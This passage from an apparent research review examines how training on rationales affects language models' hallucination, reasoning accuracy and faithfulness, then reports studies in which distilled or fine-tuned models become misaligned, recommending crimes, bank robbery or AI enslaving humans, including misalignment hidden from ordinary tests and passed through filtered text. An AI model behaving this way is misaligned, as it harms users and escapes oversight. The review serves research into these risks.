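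The effect also appeared in ordinary instruction data, though less strongly. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 varied instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts, tested with only 229 questions, fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended 2.6 points below where it started. All these results concern facts the model once knew, so they do not show whether it also guesses more about things it never knew. A general habit of answering could still explain wrong guesses of that kind.

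### Training on the model's own answers

Guessing is easier to study in longer answers, where the number of claims also depends on the model. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) begins with a small experiment on biographies written by Llama 2 7B. When the model was given retrieved documents, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without them. But training it on these more accurate biographies gave worse results than training it on the ones it had written unaided. When tested without documents, the model trained on the more accurate biographies got 35.7% of its claims right, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on the unaided ones. Both made about the same number of correct claims per biography, but the model trained on the more accurate biographies made two more false ones.

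FLAME applies this finding to general instruction data. A model first classifies each prompt by whether its answer needs facts. If it does not, as with a request for a story, FLAME keeps the human answer. Otherwise, FLAME replaces the human answer with ten answers from the pretrained model, which is given five similar prompts and their human answers as demonstrations.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 prompts. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. A judge comparing general answers preferred the FLAME version 51.2% of the time, so it followed instructions about as well. Accuracy did not improve on one of the two other factual test sets. The pretrained model, given demonstrations in its prompt, still wrote more accurate biographies,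 with 53.1% of claims correct.

### Removing claims that the model cannot recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared FLAME with other ways of matching training answers to a model's knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on human answers to 3,468 prompts, or on altered versions of them. One existing method removes claims to which the model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, a new method, starts from the model's own answers, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only those with support. Recall Rewrite, also new, starts from the human answer and removes claims that the model cannot recall. It works as follows:

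1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into single claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and general reasoning.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The model to be trained answers each question twice, without seeing the claim.
4. GPT-5 mini marks each of the ten answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
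6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

The first threshold protects against a question that gives away its answer, and the second allows for a few vague questions. Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, 79.4% passed. One true claim that failed was that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. The test can also reject a claim the model largely knows. Nine of ten answers gave the right year for Warsaw becoming the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, but the claim failed because answers to three of the five questions named the wrong city.

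The table gives results for 500 varied subjects from a benchmark called WildHalu and for biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 2 | 8,059 (76.6%) | 4 | 5,061 (36.0%) |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 (73.0%) | 6 | 5,066 (34.0%) |
| Low-probability claims removed | 0 | 8,111 (81.2%) | 3 | 5,043 (45.1%) |
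| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 (80.1%) | 6 | 3,663 (42.3%) |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 (84.2%) | 252 | 2,561 (56.2%) |

FLAME brought no improvement here. Becker and colleagues point out that a model's own answers can contain guesses as well as false beliefs, and training may reinforce both. A 4-billion-parameter model probably produces more guesses and false beliefs than the 70-billion-parameter model in the original experiment, which may explain the different result.

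Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of accurate claims but far fewer claims overall. In biographies, supported claims fell by about half and false ones by more than three-quarters. On WildHalu, supported claims fell by about a quarter and false ones by about half. Much of the drop in biographies came from refusing to write half of them, but on the 248 people whom both models described, the average number of false claims still fell from 15.6 to 8.0 and the average number of true ones from 14.7 to 10.3. A developer who cannot accept so many refusals might do better to remove low-probability claims, which raised accuracy on both tests with almost no loss of supported claims.

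Most of the refused biographies would have been poor. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the claims the ordinary model made were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. But Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse to write a joke about a tax official and to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner about which the ordinary model made 21 claims, all correct.

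These comparisons changed several features of the training answers at once. In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims among those that needed stored knowledge. Every training set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
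| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The same 302 training refusals led to 214 refused biographies in one case and 4 in another. The model evidently learned when to refuse partly from the training answers, and training on answers with unknown claims made it answer anyway. Training data with half its claims unknown was about as bad as data with all of them unknown, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline with short questions. The answers in the 0% set also contained fewer claims on average, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

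### True rationales and self-generated ones

The experiments so far used short facts or ordinary answers, so applying their results to rationales is an inference. If the results carry over, even a true expert rationale can teach a student model to guess when the rationale relies on facts the student has not learned. The risk would be greatest in subjects such as medicine, where a student can imitate the form of expert reasoning without the knowledge behind it.

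Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, came closest to directly testing the effect of rationales about facts the model does not know. They invented people with birth and death years, universities and degree subjects, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of these facts in further pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on plain questions and on 12 reasoning tasks with short rationales. In one rationale, Darreus Hsiao's degree was in dentistry and dentistry belongs to medicine, so his field is medicine. When the people in one task were unknown to the model, accuracy fell on all six groups of test questions. It fell most on the same task, but also fell on questions about real people and places, even though every rationale was true within the invented world.

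In a similar test with plain questions, a few unknown facts did much more harm when the training set contained no known facts of the same type. If a student model knows many birthplaces but no drug doses, a few medical rationales that state doses might therefore do more damage than their share of the dataset suggests. Dang and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question, and that a small amount of known material late in training largely repaired the damage. Their rationales followed fixed templates of a few sentences, so the size of the effect with longer, more varied rationales is uncertain.

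Removing unknown claims from a rationale is harder than removing them from an ordinary answer, because later steps may need them. One human answer in Becker and colleagues' data is in effect a small rationale. It says that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day, so a woodchuck would chuck a pound of wood. The model could not recall the first claim, and the rewritten answer became "a modest amount of wood". In a mathematics or medical dataset, an answer filter would discard a rationale whose conclusion had changed like this. A developer could instead put the missing fact in the question, so that the student learns to use it without having to recall it.

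Having the student write its own rationales avoids many unfamiliar facts but can reinforce false claims the student already makes. Neither low perplexity nor the recall test would catch these claims, since the student assigns them high probability and repeats them consistently. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied this in six open models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They extracted false statements from rationales that reached the right answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose the false statement before and after training on that rationale. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training set.

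Whether the model retracted the false statement later in the same rationale made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to decline questions about these facts. GPT-4.1 mini labeled 25% to 55% of the sentences in the rationales as containing false statements. Supervised fine-tuning on self-generated rationales could well have the same effect, because an answer filter keeps these rationales for the same reason that reinforcement learning rewards them.

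A stronger teacher may make fewer false statements but still pass on its confidence to the student model. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students could solve before distillation but not afterwards. When the questions depended on factual knowledge, the students had often picked up the teacher's overconfidence and generated false claims where they had previously been uncertain.

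## Audits of the reasoning that fine-tuned models write

A student model that has learned such false claims can still give correct final answers. In the iGSM experiments, a program could find invalid reasoning traces that ended in correct answers, but audits of medical reasoning rely on experts or other models as judges.

### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) audited Qwen3-8B before and after they trained it on rationales from DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set based on US medical licensing exams, and they kept only rationales that ended in the right answer. On 1,273 test questions, training raised the model's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% for single answers and from 74.7% to 84.4% for a majority vote over 64 answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence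 and its accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

The researchers then split one solution per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, mark each step separately as correct, wrong or uncertain. They gave Kimi only the question, the options, the correct answer and the step itself, so that a persuasive overall argument could not affect its verdict. They also told it to ignore tone, so that "X is" and "X may be" would get the same verdict.

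The step error rate, which excludes uncertain steps, rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after. The teacher's rate was 17.3%, so copying its errors at the same rate would not explain the increase. The average solution went from 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones to 3.2 of each.

Both changes were smaller with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B: majority-vote accuracy reached 78.8% and the step error rate reached 41.1%. This may be because rationales from a teacher in the student's own model family contain fewer facts that the student has not learned, but the experiment did not test this.

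### Checks on the judge

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit in several ways to see whether the judge or the counting method had produced the result. All the checks in the table except the main audit used 500 questions or fewer.

| Check | Step error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Kimi not shown the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
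| Solutions divided by sentence | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| Solutions divided every fixed number of words | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinician's review | 27.4% | 40.7% |

Because the untrained student often wrote numbered outlines while the trained one wrote smoother prose, Kimi rewrote each student's writing in the other's style before judging it. The gap remained. Length does not explain the gap either. The trained student's solutions were shorter, but the gap was still 17.4 points when comparing steps of similar length.

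The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. GLM and Hunyuan left more than half of the steps unjudged, and counting these as correct would reduce their gaps to less than two points. Kimi left only about 9% unjudged, and its gap stays at about 18 points whether these count as correct or wrong, so the headline figures depend heavily on this one judge.

A clinical expert also reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and most of the errors the expert marked were substantive medical falsehoods. The teacher's error rate in this review was 2.4%. The 150 steps came from three models, so each sample was small and the 13-point difference between the untrained and trained student could be due to chance, but the difference between the trained student and its teacher is much too large for that.

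### Wrong steps behind correct answers

The step error rate also rose on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, from 22.1% to 37.5%. Across all 943 questions that the trained student got right in the audited solutions, the rate was 40.5%. A developer who kept only the rationales with correct final answers and trained another model on them would therefore be using text in which Kimi marked about two-fifths of the judged steps wrong.

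The votes help explain how the answers could improve anyway. For 196 questions, the correct option had been the untrained student's second most common answer, and training moved it into first place on 123 of them. Of the 48 questions where none of the untrained student's 64 answers had been correct, training changed the result on only 7. The share of votes for the correct option rose by less than five points on average, but a small shift can decide a close vote. If 30 samples choose a wrong option and 28 the right one, switching two votes from the wrong option to the right one reverses the result. Training mainly helped the student choose among answers it could already produce, which does not require every fact in the rationale to be true.

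The student used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often after training as before, so its wording gave readers little warning that its solutions as a whole had become less reliable. Both before and after training, steps with such words were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, so readers could still use them to find the weaker steps in a solution.

In the main audit, training seemed to do the most damage to steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, where the error rate rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. When Kimi judged the steps without being given the correct answer, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance. A judge that is given the final diagnosis may mark a reasonable hypothesis as wrong because it differs from that diagnosis.

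### When accuracy and reasoning quality diverge

A MedQA answer is one of four letters, but the rationale for it contains claims about symptoms, mechanisms, drugs and rejected diagnoses, many of which can be false without changing the answer. Jiang and colleagues argue that training on such rationales is risky when the student model can imitate the form of a medical explanation but does not know all the facts it requires.

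The researchers also tested this account with other student models and subjects. The MedQA results in the table cover 500 questions. MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. For GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, they trained separate student models on rationales for those subjects.

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step errors before | Step errors after |
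|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6% | 76.6% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% | 59.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

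The larger Qwen students had smaller increases in step errors, perhaps because they started with more medical knowledge. Mistral-7B started from a much lower level, and training seems to have improved both its answers and its reasoning. But Kimi rated 14.9% of Mistral's steps as uncertain after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the improvement in reasoning would disappear.

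In mathematics, where the answer depends more directly on each step, step errors increased less. That increase may also have come from the teacher's errors, since its GSM8K solutions had a step error rate of 8.8%, compared with 6.7% for the untrained student. In ARC-Challenge, where the rationales were short and closely tied to the answer, step errors did not clearly change.

These results fit the proposed explanation, but they do not identify which part of the training causes the damage. Another study also reported conflicting results. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning raised its measure of medical knowledge by 6.2% on average, but reduced the information gain of each step, meaning how much the step reduced uncertainty about the final answer, by 38.9%. The two studies used different measures and training data, so the conflict may be less direct than it looks.

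### Distilled reasoning in chemistry

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained student models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They gave the teacher, Kimi K3, the recorded products of 40,000 reactions and had it write an explanation of how each formed. Training on these post hoc rationales raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. Two further stages, which used the student's own correct and incorrect attempts, raised it to 42.8%. A stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 26.3% to 79.0% after training on the teacher's rationales alone. The teacher scored 57.4% without being given the product.

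The researchers did not check the facts in the rationales, so the study cannot show whether chemistry has the same problem as medicine. It does include an example of a false positive in the training data, from a reaction that joins an acid to an amine. The teacher named the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that attacks the acid, but the recorded product was correct and the rationale stayed in the dataset.

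Aneesh and colleagues examined the smaller student's reasoning. Before training, every one of its solutions contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Only 11% of the teacher's rationales contained one, and after training on those rationales, 13% of the student's solutions did. Asking the trained student to consider alternatives made these phrases 2.4 times as frequent but did not improve its accuracy.

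The trained student also gave up correct answers easily. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, regardless of whether it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, compared with 3% to 6% after a neutral request to review its work. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. The student could see its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the test does not show whether it would have defended that reasoning. The test also does not show that distillation caused the problem, because the untrained student had almost no correct answers to abandon.

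Copying the teacher's style sometimes helped. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter student reached an answer within the token limit less than half the time, and training on the teacher's short rationales taught it to finish. *ReJump* (2025) found a different trade-off in students distilled from reasoning models on mathematics problems and number puzzles. In most cases, the students moved between possible solutions more like the teacher than like the model they had started from. Each solution they tried was less likely to succeed than the original model's, but they tried more solutions and answered more questions correctly.

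### Eighteen tasks with and without rationales

In medicine, accuracy rose while the reasoning got worse, but on other tasks a student's poor reasoning can reduce its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' Llama 2 student did worse on 11 of 18 tasks when trained with rationales. They read 100 cases in which this student was wrong and a copy trained on answers alone was right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, did little more than repeat the question in 23, and was sensible but missed the point of the question in 18. For example, the student classified a news item about a computer company's user conference as business rather than technology because it focused on the company's decisions.

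The answer contradicted the rationale in only two cases. Usually the student's reasoning led it to the wrong answer, while the other copy could give the right answer directly. The sample contains only failures of this kind, so it does not show how often the student's rationales were wrong overall.

Rationales were most useful on difficult tasks. Accuracy on all four mathematics datasets improved by more than 40%, and it also rose on both sets of ARC science questions. If $A$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on answers alone, written as a fraction, the trend across the tasks was roughly

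$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx 0.673 - 0.803\,A$$

The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, but a plus would mean large gains on every task. With the minus sign, rationales stop helping on tasks where a model trained on answers alone gets about 84% of questions right. The trend comes from 18 tasks and one student model, so the exact threshold is unlikely to apply elsewhere. Rationales still reduced accuracy on some tasks when the researchers tried other students, teachers and training settings.

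The study also reports that rationales improved calibration, which the researchers call "reliability". They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the student's confidence. On 12 of the 18 tasks, training with rationales gave better calibration than training on answers alone. The difference was largest on five tasks, mostly in mathematics, where the average calibration error was 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without. For example, a student that gives the same answer nine times out of ten but is right only 40% of the time would have an error of 0.5.

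Calibration improved closely in line with accuracy (correlation 0.97). However, calibration does not measure whether the statements in a rationale are true, and in the medical audit it improved while the reasoning steps got worse. Better accuracy and calibration therefore do not show that the student's explanations are safe to read or reuse.

### Faithfulness after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may also change how much the written reasoning influences the answer. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions. They cut each model's reasoning short or replaced its later steps with dots, and checked whether the final answer changed.

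Lobo and colleagues found that after training on medical or commonsense questions, Llama's answers depended less on its written steps, while the two GPT models changed little. In one solution, to a question about a painful eye, the fine-tuned Llama repeated in step after step that the symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention. For every dataset except GSM8K, the models were trained on answers without rationales, so the result mostly concerns the effect of training a model to answer directly. It is a good reason to include some reasoning in the training data, but it isn't evidence that rationales make a model unfaithful.

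Training on rationales seems to make a model use its written steps more. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that models gave before and after reasoning about commonsense and analytical questions. Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models with fuller training.

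The medical audit found a similar change within a single student. The untrained student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75 before it wrote any reasoning. After distillation this fell to 0.64, and the student's answer became fixed later in the solution. This is evidence against the idea that the trained student simply chose an answer and then wrote a justification to fit it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that written reasoning could influence a model's answer without faithfully reflecting how the model reached it.

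Selecting faithful rationales for training has mixed results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this selection made GPT-3.5's reasoning more faithful on a set of logic questions, while Llama-3-8B did worse than a simpler baseline. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, faithfulness improved but accuracy fell by about 20%.

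Following one model through its training shows more clearly when faithfulness changes. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares four public versions of OLMo-3, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It reports that the later stages alter faithfulness and sometimes reduce it. With this design, researchers can still only attribute a change to a whole stage of training, which may include many kinds of data besides rationales.

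### Hallucination in released models

Several studies have compared released reasoning models with the models they were built from. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, to test five models that they classed as distilled. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Released model | SimpleQA: starting model | SimpleQA: distilled | TriviaQA: starting model | TriviaQA: distilled |
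|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% | 5.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% | 5.2% | 60.6% | 62.3% |

Every distilled model had a lower average over the two tests, but the drop was less than three points for all except the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The distilled models sometimes repeated one faulty idea in different words until they ran out of space. They could also reach the correct answer in their reasoning and then give a different one. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, one model reached the expected answer, Freddie Keppard, in its reasoning but then answered Fred Hager.

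Yao and colleagues suggest that distillation also erased information inside the models about which answers were likely to be right. The evidence is weak because most figures in their table of internal tests are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables.

These comparisons can't show that rationales caused the decline. Besides having trained on rationales, a released model may differ from its starting model in the subjects it trained on, the number of training steps and the format of its answers. Much of this training is in mathematics and code, so a model might forget some trivia even if it trained on the same questions with answers alone. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the training data or settings. Isolating the effect of rationales would take a controlled experiment comparing training with no rationales, ordinary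 ones and carefully checked ones.

Reinforcement learning further complicates the comparison, because models trained with it can come to hallucinate more without imitating a teacher's rationales. In the same study, models that had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on factual questions, while most of those with only reinforcement learning got worse, one by 30 points on TriviaQA. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increased hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more but says researchers still disagree about models that have gone through the full training sequence.

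The result can also depend on what counts as a hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which measured how often models made up tool calls when they had no tool to use, found a higher rate for R1 (17.6%) than for V3 (10.8%). The reasoning version also had the higher rate in the other three pairs tested. The gap was much larger for Qwen3-4B (29.4% against 3.4%) than for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 (6.1% against 3.7%).

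*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that do not exist, likewise found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. These models were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something existed, but did much worse on the other kinds of prompt. Allowing more reasoning did not raise the rate, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. The length of the reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain why reasoning models hallucinate more.

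Refusals affect these rates too, as they did in the biographies written after Recall Rewrite. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that in 88.8% of the cases where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B stopped hallucinating on a SimpleQA question after reasoning for longer, it had declined to answer rather than found the right answer. With gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new hallucinations at higher effort were on questions it had previously declined. Reporting only correct answers, as the comparison of distilled models did, therefore cannot show whether a model has become more cautious or invents more facts.

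## Experiments on unwanted conduct learned from training text

Besides making a model overconfident, training text can lead it to recommend crimes, threaten people or cheat, sometimes even when the text is correct and harmless. Researchers call this conduct "misaligned". They usually measure it by asking a model open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model judge the answers.

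### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called "subliminal learning". *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original design. The researchers gave a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it write number sequences, code or reasoning traces. They then filtered out explicit and subtle references to the trait and trained a student on the rest. They trained a control student on text from an ordinary teacher.

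Student models trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered reasoning traces became misaligned too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) later measured how much misalignment a teacher can pass on through mathematics text. They made Llama-3.1-8B misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful advice or critiques about medicine or sport, then used it to teach fresh copies of the original model.

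| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to MATH problems | 25.6% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to general prompts | 57.6% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |

A judge model had checked the answers to the general prompts and removed any that still looked misaligned. The MATH set was about six times as large as the general set but passed on much less of the misalignment. Still, a developer who checked only whether the MATH solutions were correct would have no reason to reject them.

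Using human-written text did not fully prevent misalignment either. In a variant of the experiment, the student learned to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. When it trained on the teacher's own MATH answers, 28.0% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with 21.8% when it trained on the dataset's reference answers, which the teacher had not written.

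### Whether the models must be related

The original theory, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises, assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version shows why this would matter. Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters made the teacher misaligned. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs on mathematics problems, so that the teacher's outputs on those problems have moved by $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step towards these outputs under a squared-error loss, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap with the teacher's change is

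$$\langle \eta J^\top J\Delta,\; \Delta\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Training on mathematics alone thus moves the student partly in the direction that made the teacher misaligned, unless that change had no effect on the mathematics outputs. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the overlap may not be positive. The argument doesn't give the size of the effect after full training.

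Experiments disagree about whether teacher and student models must be related for a trait to pass between them. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters passed some of this skill to a student with the same base model through answers to unrelated instructions. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. Swapping teacher and student sometimes changed the strength of the transfer. These results are a reason not to rely on an unrelated teacher as a safeguard, but they are weak evidence that misalignment would spread in the same way, because the paper studied preferences in pretrained models rather than misaligned conduct.

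A teacher model's preferences don't always transfer to a student, even when both share a base model. When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number-sequence experiment, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and Qwen became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. The replication did not cover reasoning traces.

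*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise found very little change in two Llama-3 students. Its method could still approximately recover the teacher's hidden instructions from the training text, so the text may carry a signal that a particular student does not learn. The training method may also explain why results differ. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that LoRA was not necessary.

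Paraphrasing the text may not remove the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed it, but Askin and colleagues cite other studies in which models still acquired traits from paraphrased data.

### Wrong answers that lead to harmful conduct

In subliminal learning the teacher already has the unwanted trait, whereas in "emergent misalignment" a model learns narrow misbehaviour from its training examples and then misbehaves much more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no explanation. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. In some answers it proposed that AI should enslave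 humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Training on text other than code can also make a model misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on wrong answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money.

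Most of these datasets are synthetic. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written data, but found broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This makes it harder to attribute the misalignment to what the models learned from the human-written text.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about mathematics rationales. The researchers told a model to write short worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each with a wrong answer, and then to rewrite each solution three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. After Qwen3.6-27B trained on the mildest level, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after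 it trained on the most extreme level.

In one problem, a program earned 90% of the maximum reward, which was half of 240, so the correct answer is 0.9 × 120 = 108. Two wrong solutions to this problem contain no harmful advice. The mildly wrong one, from a smaller Qwen model, sets up the multiplication correctly but gives 110. The one at the most extreme level uses 10% instead of 90%, takes 480 as the maximum, multiplies it by 0.5 and answers 240.

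### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. An internal feature associated with misaligned characters became more active when 5% of the answers were incorrect, before the model's own answers showed any misalignment.

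Ordinary test questions can miss misalignment that a model has learned from mixed training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a prompt asked it to format its answers as Python text, a format resembling the training examples. With the same prompt, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

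Wang and colleagues also found that further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment. Results from Dubiński and colleagues complicate this finding. They trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, and still found more misalignment when the prompt resembled the code data, although by then the rate was only 0.41%. To detect such an effect from faulty mathematics rationales, a tester might have to phrase questions about conduct as mathematics problems.

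The share of bad data is also an incomplete measure of risk. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of a bad-advice dataset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced 20%. A percentage of bad data that is safe in one dataset may therefore be unsafe in another.

### Why wrong mathematics can look harmless

Training on wrong mathematics rationales often has little effect on accuracy, but most of the experiments that found this did not test the models' conduct. The models in the GSM8K experiment kept nearly all their general abilities as they became more misaligned, so good test scores do not guarantee good conduct.

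The kind of error probably matters too. The teacher model in Yu and colleagues' experiments was attempting to solve the problems, and many of its wrong rationales were sound apart from one slip. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' model was instructed to be wrong. Its mildest errors most resembled natural ones and produced little misalignment. Yu and colleagues also found that students trained on right rationales and those trained on wrong ones had very similar internal representations of the same mathematics solutions. This supports the idea that both sets taught the same way of working, though mathematics solutions are a poor test for a change in conduct. None of these studies compared honest mistakes with deliberate ones of the same size.

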